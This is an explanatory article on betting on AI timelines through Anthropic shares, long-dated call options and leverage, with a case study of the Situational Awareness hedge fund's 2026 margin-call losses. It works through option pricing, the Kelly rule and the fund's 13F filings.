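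An investor can combine these risks in one estimate. Suppose an investor sees a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2030, made up of a 15% chance that Anthropic leads and its shares reach $500, a 15% chance that a rival leads and the shares fall to $40, and a 10% chance that a catastrophe or a government takeover makes them worthless. If the shares are worth $90 in the remaining 60% of cases, their expected value is 75 + 6 + 0 + 54 = $135. That is only 12% above the December 3 price, or less than 3% a year over four years, which is below the yield on a two-year government bond.

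If the same investor instead gives Anthropic a 25% chance of leading and its rivals 5%, the expected value rises to $181, a gain of about 50%, even though the chance of transformative AI is still 40%. A short timeline is therefore a poor reason to buy Anthropic at this price unless the investor also has good reason to think that Anthropic will win or that the winner's shares will be worth far more than $500.

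## Using options to bet on a date

A call option expires on a set date, so it lets an investor bet on when AI will arrive more precisely than shares, which never expire. The buyer can't lose more than the price of the option and never faces a margin call, and a big enough jump in the asset's price can pay many times the stake. That seems to suit someone who expects a sudden change within a few years, but the bet pays off only if the asset rises a long way before the option expires.

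### What a call should cost

Take a share index at $100 and a call that lets its owner buy it for $150 in two years. The $150 is the strike price. Traders describe such a call as far out of the money, because the index is nowhere near the strike. They usually start from the Black–Scholes formula, which gives the price as

*C* = *S* N(*d*₁) − *K*e^(−*rT*) N(*d*₂)

*d*₁ = [ln(*S*/*K*) + (*r* + *v*²/2)*T*]/(*v*√*T*), *d*₂ = *d*₁ − *v*√*T*

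Here *S* is the index, *K* the strike, *r* the interest rate and *T* the number of years left. N(*x*) is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve is below *x*. The volatility, *v*, measures how much the index typically moves in a year.

With 4% interest and 20% volatility, N(*d*₁) is 15.6% and N(*d*₂) is 9.8%, so the call costs 15.64 − 13.59 = $2.05. If the index is at $200 at expiry, the owner receives $50, about 24 times the cost. If it is at $140 at expiry and reaches $200 a month later, the owner receives nothing.

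The formula contains no forecast of growth. A trader who sells the call can protect themselves by borrowing money to buy some of the index, then adjusting the amount as the price moves. If volatility turns out as expected, the trader ends up with enough to pay the buyer whether the index rises or falls. They can therefore sell calls without forming an opinion about AI. But this protection works only if prices move in small steps, and a sudden jump would leave the seller short of money.

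If the index either reaches $200 or finishes below $150, the buyer needs at least a 4.4% chance of $200 to break even. That is $2.22, the $2.05 cost plus two years of forgone interest, divided by the $50 payoff. The table gives the break-even probability at other volatilities.

| Volatility | Price of the call | Payout if the price doubles | Break-even chance of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $0.67 | 74 times the cost | 1.5% |
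| 20% | $2.05 | 24 times | 4.4% |
| 30% | $6.27 | 8 times | 13.6% |
| 49% | $16.41 | 3 times | 36% |

These are the chances that the index doubles within two years, which is a much stronger claim than AI arriving within two years. If an investor thinks AI's arrival has only a 25% chance of doubling the index that quickly, they need to put the chance of arrival above about 18% for the bet to be worthwhile at 20% volatility, and above 54% at 30% volatility.

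The buyer can also sell early. If the index is at $130 after one year, the call is worth $5.27, more than two and a half times its cost, even though the index has not reached the strike. If the index is still at $100, the call is worth only $0.32. The call's price can also rise without any change in the index. If traders start to expect 30% volatility instead of 20%, the price of a new two-year call triples.

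### The index-call strategy

In 2024 a user of the forum LessWrong described buying such calls to bet on AI (lc, *My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy*). lc had noticed that traders charged very little for the right to buy a US index at 30% or 40% above its current price, because they thought such a large rise within two or three years was extremely unlikely. lc expected AI, or even the expectation of it, to push the whole market up that far. The calls would then compensate lc for losing their livelihood as a programmer.

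lc chose indexes because sellers charge much more for calls on single technology shares. A fund of the whole US market has never gained much more than 50% in a year, so sellers treat it as safe. In the comments under *My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy*, lc listed three-year calls on SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500, with a strike of $750, and on the Nasdaq-100 fund QQQ. There were also two-year calls on a fund of the whole market and on a semiconductor fund.

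Some of lc's evidence that traders had ignored AI is good. Traders lc knew said the subject never came up at work, and Nvidia's shares kept jumping after each earnings report, as if investors were only extrapolating from the latest quarter. But lc was wrong to infer from ordinary Nasdaq futures prices that traders saw less than a 1% chance of an AI boom before 2030 or expected little growth from one. A Nasdaq future is an agreement to buy the index at a set price on a set date, and that price depends only on today's index, interest rates and dividends. If it were higher, traders could borrow money, buy the index, sell the future and make a riskless profit.

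Several commenters doubted that an index would capture the gains. If a company that makes up 10% of the index quadruples while the rest lose 20%, the index rises by only 12% and the call expires worthless. *In hindsight, the answer here was “buy NVIDIA call options”*, an earlier LessWrong post, predicted that businesses with no role in AI would become almost worthless if AI went well. On that view, calls on a few AI companies are a better bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that higher interest rates could also hold down the whole market.

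lc began buying calls in January 2024, and their quoted value had doubled by the time of the post. lc attributed part of the gain to lucky timing around events such as Federal Reserve announcements. About 18 months later, a commenter judged the thesis basically right.

The SPY call may still end up worthless. The S&P 500 closed at 7,301.65 on December 4, 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). That corresponds to about $733 for SPY, which has to gain more than 2% for the call to pay anything, and a three-year call from early 2024 should have only weeks left. A buyer who sold after the early doubling did far better than a buyer with the same view of AI who held on.

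A much larger bet has gone worse. Bloomberg's *Trader Bets $21 Million on a 30% S&P 500 Rally* (2025) reports that in October 2025 one trader spent $20.9 million on calls that would pay if the S&P 500 rose above 9,000 by December 2026. The index was then around 6,900 and has since gained only about 6%, even though AI progress sped up sharply. It now needs to rise another 23% within weeks, so the calls will almost certainly expire worthless, though the trader may have already sold them.

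Sapphire proposed calls with later expiries and higher strikes in *Tail SP 500 Call Options* (2025). With the S&P 500 at about 6,100, Sapphire calculated that a 12,000-strike call would return 100 times the money invested if the index rose to 14,000 by the end of 2028. A commenter worked out that the call's price implied a 1.8% chance of any profit, whereas the index had doubled in 4.3% of four-year periods since 1927.

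That comparison is weaker than it looks because there are only about 93 such periods. The 4.3% is four of them, and they overlap, so two or three episodes may account for all four. The S&P 500 has risen 20% since Sapphire's post and would have to rise another 64% by December 2028 just to reach the strike.

The calls could also become more valuable well before then. Another commenter on *Tail SP 500 Call Options* estimated that a December 2029 call with a strike of 10,000, then trading at about $170, would be worth $370 if traders priced it at 20% volatility instead of 14.9%, and $600 at 25%. This is the best argument for the strategy, because the buyer only needs other investors to become less certain about the future. But one contract covers 100 units of the index, so it cost about $17,000.

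### The price of volatility in late 2026

Traders compare options by their implied volatility, the volatility at which the formula gives the market price. Options Analysis Suite's *S&P 500 Index (SPX) Options Chain* (2026) gives 19.8% on November 20, 2026, for S&P 500 options expiring in December 2028 with strikes near the current index level, very close to the 20% in the worked example. The site's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Options Chain* (2026) gives 49.1% for Nvidia options expiring in January 2029, shown in the last row of the table above.

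At 49% volatility, Nvidia's shares would have to rise to about five and a half times their starting price for the call to pay 24 times its cost. The company was worth about $3 trillion that day, so it would have to reach nearly $17 trillion in two years. Someone who bought Nvidia calls expecting the shares to double would need to be at least 36% sure that they would.

Far-out-of-the-money index calls are often cheaper than these figures suggest, because traders assume less volatility for strikes well above the index. When QQQ was at $481.48, a commenter on lc's post found a January 2027 call with a strike of $720 offered at $8.50, and calculated its Black–Scholes value as $9.70. The difference isn't evidence that the call was underpriced, because the calculation probably used the same volatility for every strike, and large rises in an index have usually been slower and calmer than large falls.

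The November prices also date from a time when traders expected high volatility. The VIX, which tracks the volatility they expect from the S&P 500 over the next month, fell from 40 to below 19 in six trading days, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Just Made History* (2026). The implied volatility of long-dated options changes much less. On November 20, it was 18.9% for options expiring in December 2031, compared with 31.2% for those with four weeks left. Still, two-year calls were probably a little cheaper relative to the index by early December.

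Index options have looked cheap next to options on single shares for much of the year. In *Week of 5/11/2026*, a market commentary from the exchange operator Cboe, Xu (2026) found that the gap between index and single-share volatility was wider than it had been about 98% of the time. When technology shares rise and other shares fall, the movements partly cancel out, so the index moves less than the shares in it. Moontower's *The Singularity Trade* (2026) points out that this offsetting would end if one company reached the singularity and absorbed the rest, since the index would then consist of that company. A buyer of index calls would gain from the increase in the index's volatility.

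But traders are no longer ignoring the chance of a large rise in technology shares. Xu also described a sharp increase in call buying by ordinary investors, and Moontower showed that calls on QQQ were getting more expensive relative to puts. lc complained that sellers weren't charging for the chance of an AI boom, but that is less true of these calls now than it was in 2024.

Option buyers also lose money to the gap between the buying and selling price, which in November averaged 9.5% for S&P 500 options, 10% for Nvidia and 5.2% for SPY, according to the site's *State Street SPDR S&P 500 ETF (SPY) Options Chain* (2026). If a call sells for $2.15 and dealers will buy it back for $1.95, a buyer who resells it immediately loses 9%. The gap is usually wider for distant expiries and high strikes. Sapphire's commenters advised buyers to offer a price near the middle of the gap and raise it slowly.

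### What such calls have returned

In theory, these calls should be very profitable even without AI. If the index earns an average of 8% a year instead of the 4% interest rate, the call in the worked example has an expected payout of $3.97, nearly twice its cost. A call behaves like a leveraged holding of the index, and a higher strike gives more leverage, so calls with higher strikes should earn more.

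Calls with higher strikes have earned lower returns. Hu and Liu (2022), in *The Pricing of Volatility and Jump Risks*, measured the returns on one-month S&P 500 calls from 1998 to 2015 for a buyer who paid the midpoint between the bid and ask prices and held to expiry. Calls with a strike equal to the index gained 6.5% a month on average. Those with a strike 4% above the index lost 1.5%, and those with a strike 8% above it lost 25%.

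Calls on single shares show the same pattern. Ni's *Stock Option Returns, A Puzzle* found that out-of-the-money calls lost money on average between 1996 and 2005. LeCompte's *Returns for Call Options on Individual Stocks* reports that Ni's one-month calls with strikes more than 15% above the share price lost 28% on average. When Hu (2020) sorted shares into five groups by volatility, one-month calls on the most volatile group returned 13.8 percentage points a month less than calls on the least volatile, even with strikes close to the share price. Most AI shares would belong in the most volatile group.

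One explanation is that some buyers enjoy gambling and overpay for a small chance of a huge win. Ni found some preliminary evidence for this. Hu and Liu cite a 2010 paper by Bakshi, Madan and Panayotov for another explanation, that short sellers buy calls to protect themselves against rising prices. Hu and Liu's own explanation is that investors dislike volatile markets, so they accept a poor average return on calls, which gain value when the market becomes more volatile. Their model that includes this effect matches the average returns at every strike. The finance researcher Tobias Sichert gave a similar explanation to the publication Structured Retail Products (2023).

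All these results are for one-month options, while lc's lasted two or three years. The comparison still has some basis, since at 20% volatility an 8% rise in a month is about as unusual as a 50% rise in two years. If the call in the worked example also lost 25% on average, its buyer would get back about $1.54 for each $2.05 paid.

However, nothing like transformative AI happened between 1998 and 2015, and a few very large payouts can change the average completely. An extra one-percentage-point chance that the index doubles is worth 50 cents, which nearly makes up the loss. The poor record is therefore a strong reason for people with no particular view to avoid these calls, but a weak one for somebody who sees a 10% chance of a doubling, whose bigger concern is whether the 10% is right.

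### Expiries and timelines

The earlier LessWrong post reported that the longest calls on AI companies lasted 39 months, too short for the timeline its author wanted to bet on. In 2021 Cboe added S&P 500 options lasting three to five years, which institutions had previously traded privately, according to the trading firm Optiver. The longest now expires on December 19, 2031, a date Cboe added a year ago (Cboe's *Changes to Available Expirations for SPX and XSP Options*, 2025). The longest SPY and Nvidia options expire in January 2029.

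The table compares these dates with three timelines. It assumes that AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, so a ten-year median means about 7% a year. The last two columns assume that someone keeps buying the two-year call from the worked example, always at $2.05, until AI arrives at the median date and doubles the index before the last call expires.

| Median arrival | Chance of arrival by January 2029 | Chance of arrival by December 2031 | Total cost of the calls | Payout |
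|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 39% | 69% | $4.10 for two | 12 times the cost |
| 10 years | 14% | 29% | $10.25 for five | 5 times |
| 20 years | 7% | 16% | $20.50 for ten | 2.4 times |

Even if the median forecast for AI's arrival is three years away, AI is more likely than not to arrive after the last Nvidia option expires. If the median is 20 years away, a correct forecast pays so little that an index fund would probably do better, since its owner also gets 20 years of normal growth.

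Renewal also requires the index to jump within the life of a single call. If the index doubles steadily over five years, it gains about 32% every two years, and a series of two-year calls with strikes 50% above the index never pays. A single call expiring in December 2031 with a strike of $150 would pay $50. By the formula, that call costs about $9.60, ignoring dividends, so the buyer gets five times their money instead of 24. Tax also makes long holdings less attractive. Sapphire notes that the US taxes holders of S&P 500 index options every year on unrealized gains, while holders of SPY options pay when they sell.

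One commenter on lc's post suggested avoiding the cost of renewal by selling one call with a low strike and using the money to buy several with a high one. The trade suits someone who expects the index to rise either a great deal or very little. At the worked example's prices, a call with a strike of $110 sells for $10.58, enough to buy five with a strike of $150. If the index ends below $110, the investor keeps the 33 cents left over. If it doubles, they make about $160. But if it rises to exactly $150, they lose nearly $40. Their broker will also demand collateral while the trade is open.

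Investors can also use options to bet on a range of dates. Someone who expects the jump after 2028 but before 2032 could buy the December 2031 call for $9.60 and sell a December 2028 call with the same strike for about $2.10. The sale cuts the cost by more than a fifth, but the investor gives up most of the gain from an earlier jump.

An investor with a ten-year timeline might still buy a five-year call, because other investors could start to expect AI long before it exists. lc gave this as the reason for buying in 2024, even though lc thought large-scale automation might not come until 2030. Such a buyer could still lose the whole stake when the call expires in 2031, even if AI arrives in 2036 as they predicted.

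People who think AI is far away can take the other side. Somebody who already owns the index at $100 could sell the two-year call against it and collect $2.05, or about 1% of its value a year. According to the formula, they would keep the full $2.05 about nine times in ten. If the index reached $200, they would give up $50 of their gain.

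## Borrowed money and the Situational Awareness fund

An investor who borrows to buy shares can lose more than they put in, unlike the buyer of a call option, and the lender can force them to sell after prices have fallen. In July 2026, borrowing nearly destroyed the best-known fund that bets on short AI timelines, even though AI progress sped up that year.

### How a fall becomes a forced sale

Suppose an investor with $10,000 borrows another $30,000 and buys $40,000 of shares, a leverage of 4. If the shares fall by 25%, they are worth $30,000, which is what the investor owes, so the investor's own $10,000 is gone. At a leverage of 5, a fall of 20% has the same effect.

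Lenders don't wait that long. After a 10% fall, the shares are worth $36,000 and the investor's part of that is $6,000, so the leverage has risen from 4 to 6 without any new borrowing. If the lender allows no more than 4, the investor has to add cash or sell $12,000 of shares, a third of the holding. If the investor sells and the shares then return to their original price, the remaining ones are worth about $26,700. The debt is $18,000, which leaves the investor with about $8,700, 13% less than at the start.

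A large investor who sells a third of a big holding also pushes the price down, which can set off the next margin call.

Most individuals can't borrow this much. US rules usually limit a broker's loan to half the price of the shares, which is a leverage of 2. If the broker requires the customer's own money to stay above 25% of the position, the margin call comes after the shares fall by a third. Nvidia's shares fell further than that in 2022.

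### The Kelly rule

Leverage multiplies each gain and loss by the same factor, but the overall loss from ups and downs grows much faster than the leverage. If a share rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, $100 becomes $96. An investor who keeps leverage at 4 throughout gains 80% and then loses 80%, which turns $100 into $36, a loss 16 times as large.

The Kelly rule, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, finds the leverage at which money grows fastest in the long run. If *m* is the expected yearly return above the interest on the loan, *v* is the volatility and *L* is the leverage, capital typically grows faster than the interest rate by about

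*Lm* − *L*²*v*²/2

The first term is the extra return from borrowing, and the second is the growth lost to volatility. Growth is highest when *L* = *m*/*v*², the expected excess return divided by the variance.

At 40% volatility, the variance is 0.4², or 0.16. An expected excess return of 20% therefore supports a leverage of 0.20/0.16 = 1.25. A leverage of 4 would need an expected excess return of 64% a year. The table gives the typical growth rate above the interest rate for three expected returns.

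| Leverage | Growth if the excess return is 10% | Growth if it is 20% | Growth if it is 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 3% | 9% | 37% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| 2.5 | −25% | 0% | 110% |
| 4 | −88% | −48% | 128% |

(These rates compound continuously, so −48% means losing about 38% of the capital in a year.)

Nobody knows the expected return on AI shares, and guessing too high is much more dangerous than guessing too low. If the true figure is 20%, an investor who guesses 10% will choose a leverage of 0.625 and still get three quarters of the best possible growth, while one who guesses 40% will choose 2.5 and get no growth. Investors also tend to buy the shares they are most optimistic about, so their estimates for those shares are more likely to be too high. Someone who gives equal odds to an excess return of 20% and to an ordinary 5% should use the average of 12.5%, which supports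 a leverage of only 0.78 and therefore no borrowing.

The same applies to a belief about timelines. In an earlier example, an investor who saw a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2030 valued a $100 share at $208, an expected return of about 20% a year over four years. At 40% volatility and with an interest-free loan, the rule recommends leverage of 1.25. When the share's value with AI was $150 instead of $400, the valuation dropped to $108, or a return of about 2% a year. The rule then recommends putting about 12% of the investor's money into the share, even though the timeline is the same.

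Even an enormous expected return doesn't always justify borrowing. A bet with a 10% chance of paying 100 times the stake and a 90% chance of paying nothing returns ten times the stake on average. For a yes-or-no bet like this, the Kelly rule sets the fraction of capital to stake by dividing the chance of losing by the odds, here 99 to 1, and subtracting the result from the chance of winning. That gives 0.1 − 0.9/99, or about 9% of the investor's capital.

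The rule also assumes that prices move smoothly and that the investor can always trade at the quoted price. Neither is true in a crash, so many investors who use the rule take at most half the leverage it recommends.

### A fund built on a forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay. In it he argued that AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, the same year.

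Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, backed the fund, as did the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. It began with about $225 million, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reports that Aschenbrenner put almost all his own wealth into it. One of the fund's investors told Goldman that Aschenbrenner chose a hedge fund over a venture capital fund because AGI would affect the whole economy, so the most liquid markets were the best place to bet on it. In a podcast at the launch, Aschenbrenner said that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x".

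The fund planned to buy shares that would gain from AI and short industries that would fall behind. It gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. By early 2026 it had moved towards electricity and computing capacity, which Aschenbrenner expected to be the real bottlenecks. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) lists Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, as the fund's largest reported holding at the end of 2025. The fund also invested in former Bitcoin miners, whose sites already had the grid connections that AI data centres need.

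### What the filings left out

Large US investment managers have to send the SEC a list of their holdings every quarter, on a form called the 13F. Investors studied this fund's lists closely, and many copied them. DaveManuel.com's *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) goes through the one for March 31, 2026, which became public on May 18. These were the largest share holdings and the put options:

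| Position | What the company does | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom Energy | Fuel cells that power data centres | $879 million |
| Sandisk | Memory | $724 million |
| CoreWeave | Rents out AI computing | $556 million |
| IREN | Bitcoin miner moving into AI hosting | $401 million |
| Core Scientific | Bitcoin miner moving into AI hosting | $389 million |
| Put options | Mostly on chip companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD | $8.46 billion |

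The puts made up 62% of the total, so the fund appeared to be betting heavily against chip stocks. One analyst wrote that Aschenbrenner "may have just called the top".

But a 13F gives the value of the shares an option covers, not what the option cost. The Nvidia puts appeared at $1.57 billion because they covered about 9 million shares worth $174 each. If each put had cost $10 a share (an invented price), the fund would have paid about $90 million and could have lost no more than that. The form also omits the strike price and expiry date, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the puts would pay after a 10% fall or only after a crash.

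This way of counting also exaggerated the fund's growth. Reported holdings rose from $5.52 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.68 billion three months later, and DaveManuel.com describes the portfolio as having more than doubled. Without the puts, the total would have fallen to $5.22 billion.

A 13F also omits short positions in shares, private holdings, shares listed only abroad, and borrowing. It can be 45 days old when it appears. It does include exchange-traded options that the fund has bought, although Goldman says it omits derivatives. The March filing therefore didn't show the fund's shorts on software companies, its stake in Anthropic or its debts, and these turned out to matter more than anything it listed.

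The filing for September 30 caused a different misunderstanding. Reported holdings had dropped by 92% in a quarter, and Beren (2026) warned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* that this might not be the retreat it seemed. Klotter (2026) wrongly wrote in a German article, *Nicht schon wieder*, that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026, when it was well ahead for the year as of September 30. Most of the missing shares had gone to another hedge fund, and the cash had gone to the lenders.

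### July 2026

The fund reported a gain of 439% for the first half of 2026. Then memory and data centre shares fell sharply as investors worried about the cost of AI construction. Sandisk dropped 56% in barely a month, according to The Next Web. Faber (2026) reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that four of the fund's largest holdings (Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave) each lost more than 35% in July.

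The software shorts, a bet that AI would ruin those companies, added to the losses instead of offsetting them, because software shares rose while the AI shares fell. The Free Press' *How to lose 35 billion* puts both moves at around 30%. Suppose a fund with $100 of its own money holds $250 of AI shares and has shorted $150 of software shares. If the AI shares fall by 30% and the software shares rise by 30%, it loses $75 on the AI shares and $45 on the shorts, or $120 in total.

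TEBI, an investing site that summarises reporting by the Financial Times, says an executive at one of the banks recalled several earlier margin calls over the previous year. On July 23 Intel announced strong earnings, but its shares fell, reportedly because Aschenbrenner was selling aggressively to recover his losses. The next day he sent investors a letter with the 439% figure, which was his own and unaudited, and invited them to add money on August 1.

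*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that rival traders worked out what the fund owned and shorted those holdings, expecting forced sales. The fund sold shares to meet the banks' demands, which pushed prices down and led to more demands. Aschenbrenner compared it to a bank run. This is a particular danger for a well-known fund with few holdings. The filings that copycats had used to decide what to buy also gave rivals a good idea of what the fund would have to sell.

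The fund tried to raise cash from its private investments, including $3.5 billion of its Anthropic stake, but that deal fell through. Before the market opened on July 30, it sold most of its public portfolio to the hedge fund Citadel at more than 10% below market prices. Varma's *Trading 000* cites a Financial Times estimate that these shares were worth about $16 billion, so the discount cost the fund at least $1.6 billion. The fund paid off its lenders and survived, but lost 67% for the month.

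The shares may have rebounded by 15–29% about a day after the sale, according to 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), a Chinese account of the episode. The article gets parts of Aschenbrenner's biography wrong, so its figures should be treated with some caution. It also cites reports that in August the SEC sent subpoenas to four large banks about the timing of trades. The inquiry was at an early stage, and the SEC had accused nobody of wrongdoing.

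### How much the fund had borrowed

News reports describe the fund's leverage in several ways. Roytburg writes both that it was "leveraged three to four times" and that it borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of capital, which are different amounts. A fund leveraged three to four times borrows $2 to $3 for each dollar of capital, and a 25% to 33% fall in its holdings wipes it out. A fund that borrows $3 to $4 is leveraged four to five times, and a 20% to 25% fall wipes it out.

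*How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports leverage of "up to 400%". This could mean total holdings of four times the fund's capital, or debts of four times its capital. Hedge funds also often add their short positions to their shares when they calculate leverage. By that measure, the fund in the example above, with $250 of shares and $150 of shorts, has leverage of 400%, even though its shares are worth only two and a half times its capital.

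It is also unclear whether the fund's reported peak of $45 billion included borrowed money. Roytburg calls the figure capital and Son calls it assets, while Faber described a $24 billion fund at the end of July. If the $45 billion was all capital, and the fund borrowed three or four dollars for each dollar of it, it would have owed $135 billion to $180 billion. That is hard to believe of a fund whose public portfolio was down to about $16 billion by the time Citadel bought it. If the $45 billion included borrowed money at a leverage of 4, the fund's own capital was about $11 billion, and a 67% loss would have left less than $4 billion. Reports say about $10 billion was left, which after a 67% loss implies capital of about $30 billion at the start of July.

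The size of the loss also suggests that a leverage of 4 didn't apply to the whole fund. A fund that started July at that leverage, with everything in shares that fell by 35%, would have lost 140% of its capital if it didn't sell, and about 82% if it sold steadily to keep its leverage at 4. A loss of 67% fits a leverage of roughly 2 to 2.6. The most likely explanation is that the higher figures describe only the public bets, or the worst moment, while the private stakes carried little debt and kept their value.

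### From 100 to 539 to 189

The fund was still far ahead for the year after these losses. $100 invested on January 1, 2026 was worth $539 at the end of June, and the 67% loss cut this to about $178 by the end of July. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* cites an investor letter reporting a 65% loss after fees for the whole third quarter. That leaves $539 × 0.35, or about $189, which matches the 88.5% gain in the letter for the year through September.

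Investors' returns depended almost entirely on when they joined. Aschenbrenner claimed in his July letter that the fund had gained 1,551% from its launch to the end of June, and the first row of this table is based on that figure.

| Date of a $100 investment | Value on September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Launch in 2024 | About $578 |
| January 1, 2026 | About $189 |
| July 1, 2026 | $35 |

Investors who joined in July need a 186% gain to break even. The fund also earned its best returns on relatively little money. The original $225 million would have grown to about $3.7 billion by the end of June, about an eighth of the roughly $30 billion the fund seems to have had.

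### A good forecast or a good market

Many people who have written about the collapse think Aschenbrenner was right about AI but bet too much. *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026) reports that Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, blames conviction for making the positions too large. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct* similarly faults his timing and leverage.

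There is good evidence for this view. The forecast of AGI around 2027 looked extreme in 2024, but the AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. The fund also chose some shares very well. DaveManuel.com reports that by the spring of 2026 the fund had made more than 800% on Sandisk, far more than a typical AI share earned. The fund bought AI shares in January 2025, when investors alarmed by DeepSeek's R1 were selling them.

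Its Anthropic stake is stronger evidence because it didn't depend on a rise in listed shares. The fund invested in early 2025, and the stake has since risen about 14.8-fold, according to *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The fund kept the stake through the collapse. If the part on offer in July was worth $3.5 billion, the whole stake made up at least a third of the roughly $10 billion that remained. Ordinary investors couldn't have copied this investment before Anthropic's IPO.

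Critics think the gains came from borrowing during a boom. Son quotes some who call Aschenbrenner more lucky than smart, and notes that he had never managed money before. Some of the profits clearly came from something other than a correct view of AGI. In early 2025, the fund disclosed call options on about $459 million of Intel shares. Goldman points out that these looked prescient only after the US government and Nvidia invested in Intel, which a forecast about AGI didn't predict.

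Leverage could also account for much of the 439%. Suppose a fund starts the year with $100 of its own money and $300 of loans, and its shares rise by 110% in six months. The shares are then worth $840, which leaves $540 after subtracting the debt, a gain of 440%. Without borrowing, the same shares would have turned $100 into $210, which is still an excellent result for six months but would have attracted much less attention.

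By the end of June, the imaginary fund's leverage has dropped to about 1.6, because its own money has grown while its debt has stayed the same. If its shares then fall by 35%, it has $246 left and probably never gets a margin call. If the real fund's leverage was near 4 in July, it had almost certainly kept borrowing against its profits, and that borrowing created the danger. The imaginary fund was also lucky. If the 35% fall had come in January, before the rise, it would have lost everything with the same forecast and the same shares.

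Both views are partly right. The forecast probably helped the fund choose good investments, but we can't tell how much from two years of returns during one boom. The July loss is even weaker evidence against the forecast, because investors sold over the cost of AI construction and the fund's own troubles, not because AI had stalled.

The borrowing is easier to judge. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly rule accounts for risk through the variance, although the article describes going full Kelly as seeking the highest possible return with no regard for risk. At 40% volatility and an expected excess return of 20% a year, a leverage of 4 is more than three times what the rule allows. The rule would allow that leverage if the expected excess return were 64% a year, which someone who thought AGI could bring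 a hundredfold gain might well have expected. But the fund's shares were probably much more volatile than that, and at 80% volatility, a leverage of 4 would need an expected excess return of 256% a year.

### The fund without loans

Aschenbrenner hasn't become more cautious about AI. In a letter dated November 24, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and said most of today's companies would lose their value on the way, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028* (Dina, 2026). 凤凰网 reports that he expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November. He admits in the letter that he assumed the curve behind these dates rather than fitting it to data.

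He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Professional investors mostly expect $120 billion to $200 billion for Anthropic alone, so his view of AI is still far from the market's.

The fund has now stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and begun looking for a chief risk officer, though Dina reports that Aschenbrenner hasn't ruled out smaller loans. In his letter, he promises investors that the fund will accept large swings in value but will never again risk its survival, however wrong its forecasts turn out to be. After Anthropic's IPO, about 70% of the portfolio was in public shares and 30% in private companies, and he said the fund might reduce its Anthropic holding.

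The October sell-off was an early test of the new approach. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that on September 30 the fund owned more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian AI cloud company, and call options on Nebius, Sandisk and Bloom Energy. SharonAI's shares fell by 58% in October and another 11% in the first half of November. The filing doesn't show whether the fund kept its shares. If it did, no bank could force it to sell, and it lost about $275 million, or less than 3% of a $10 billion fund.
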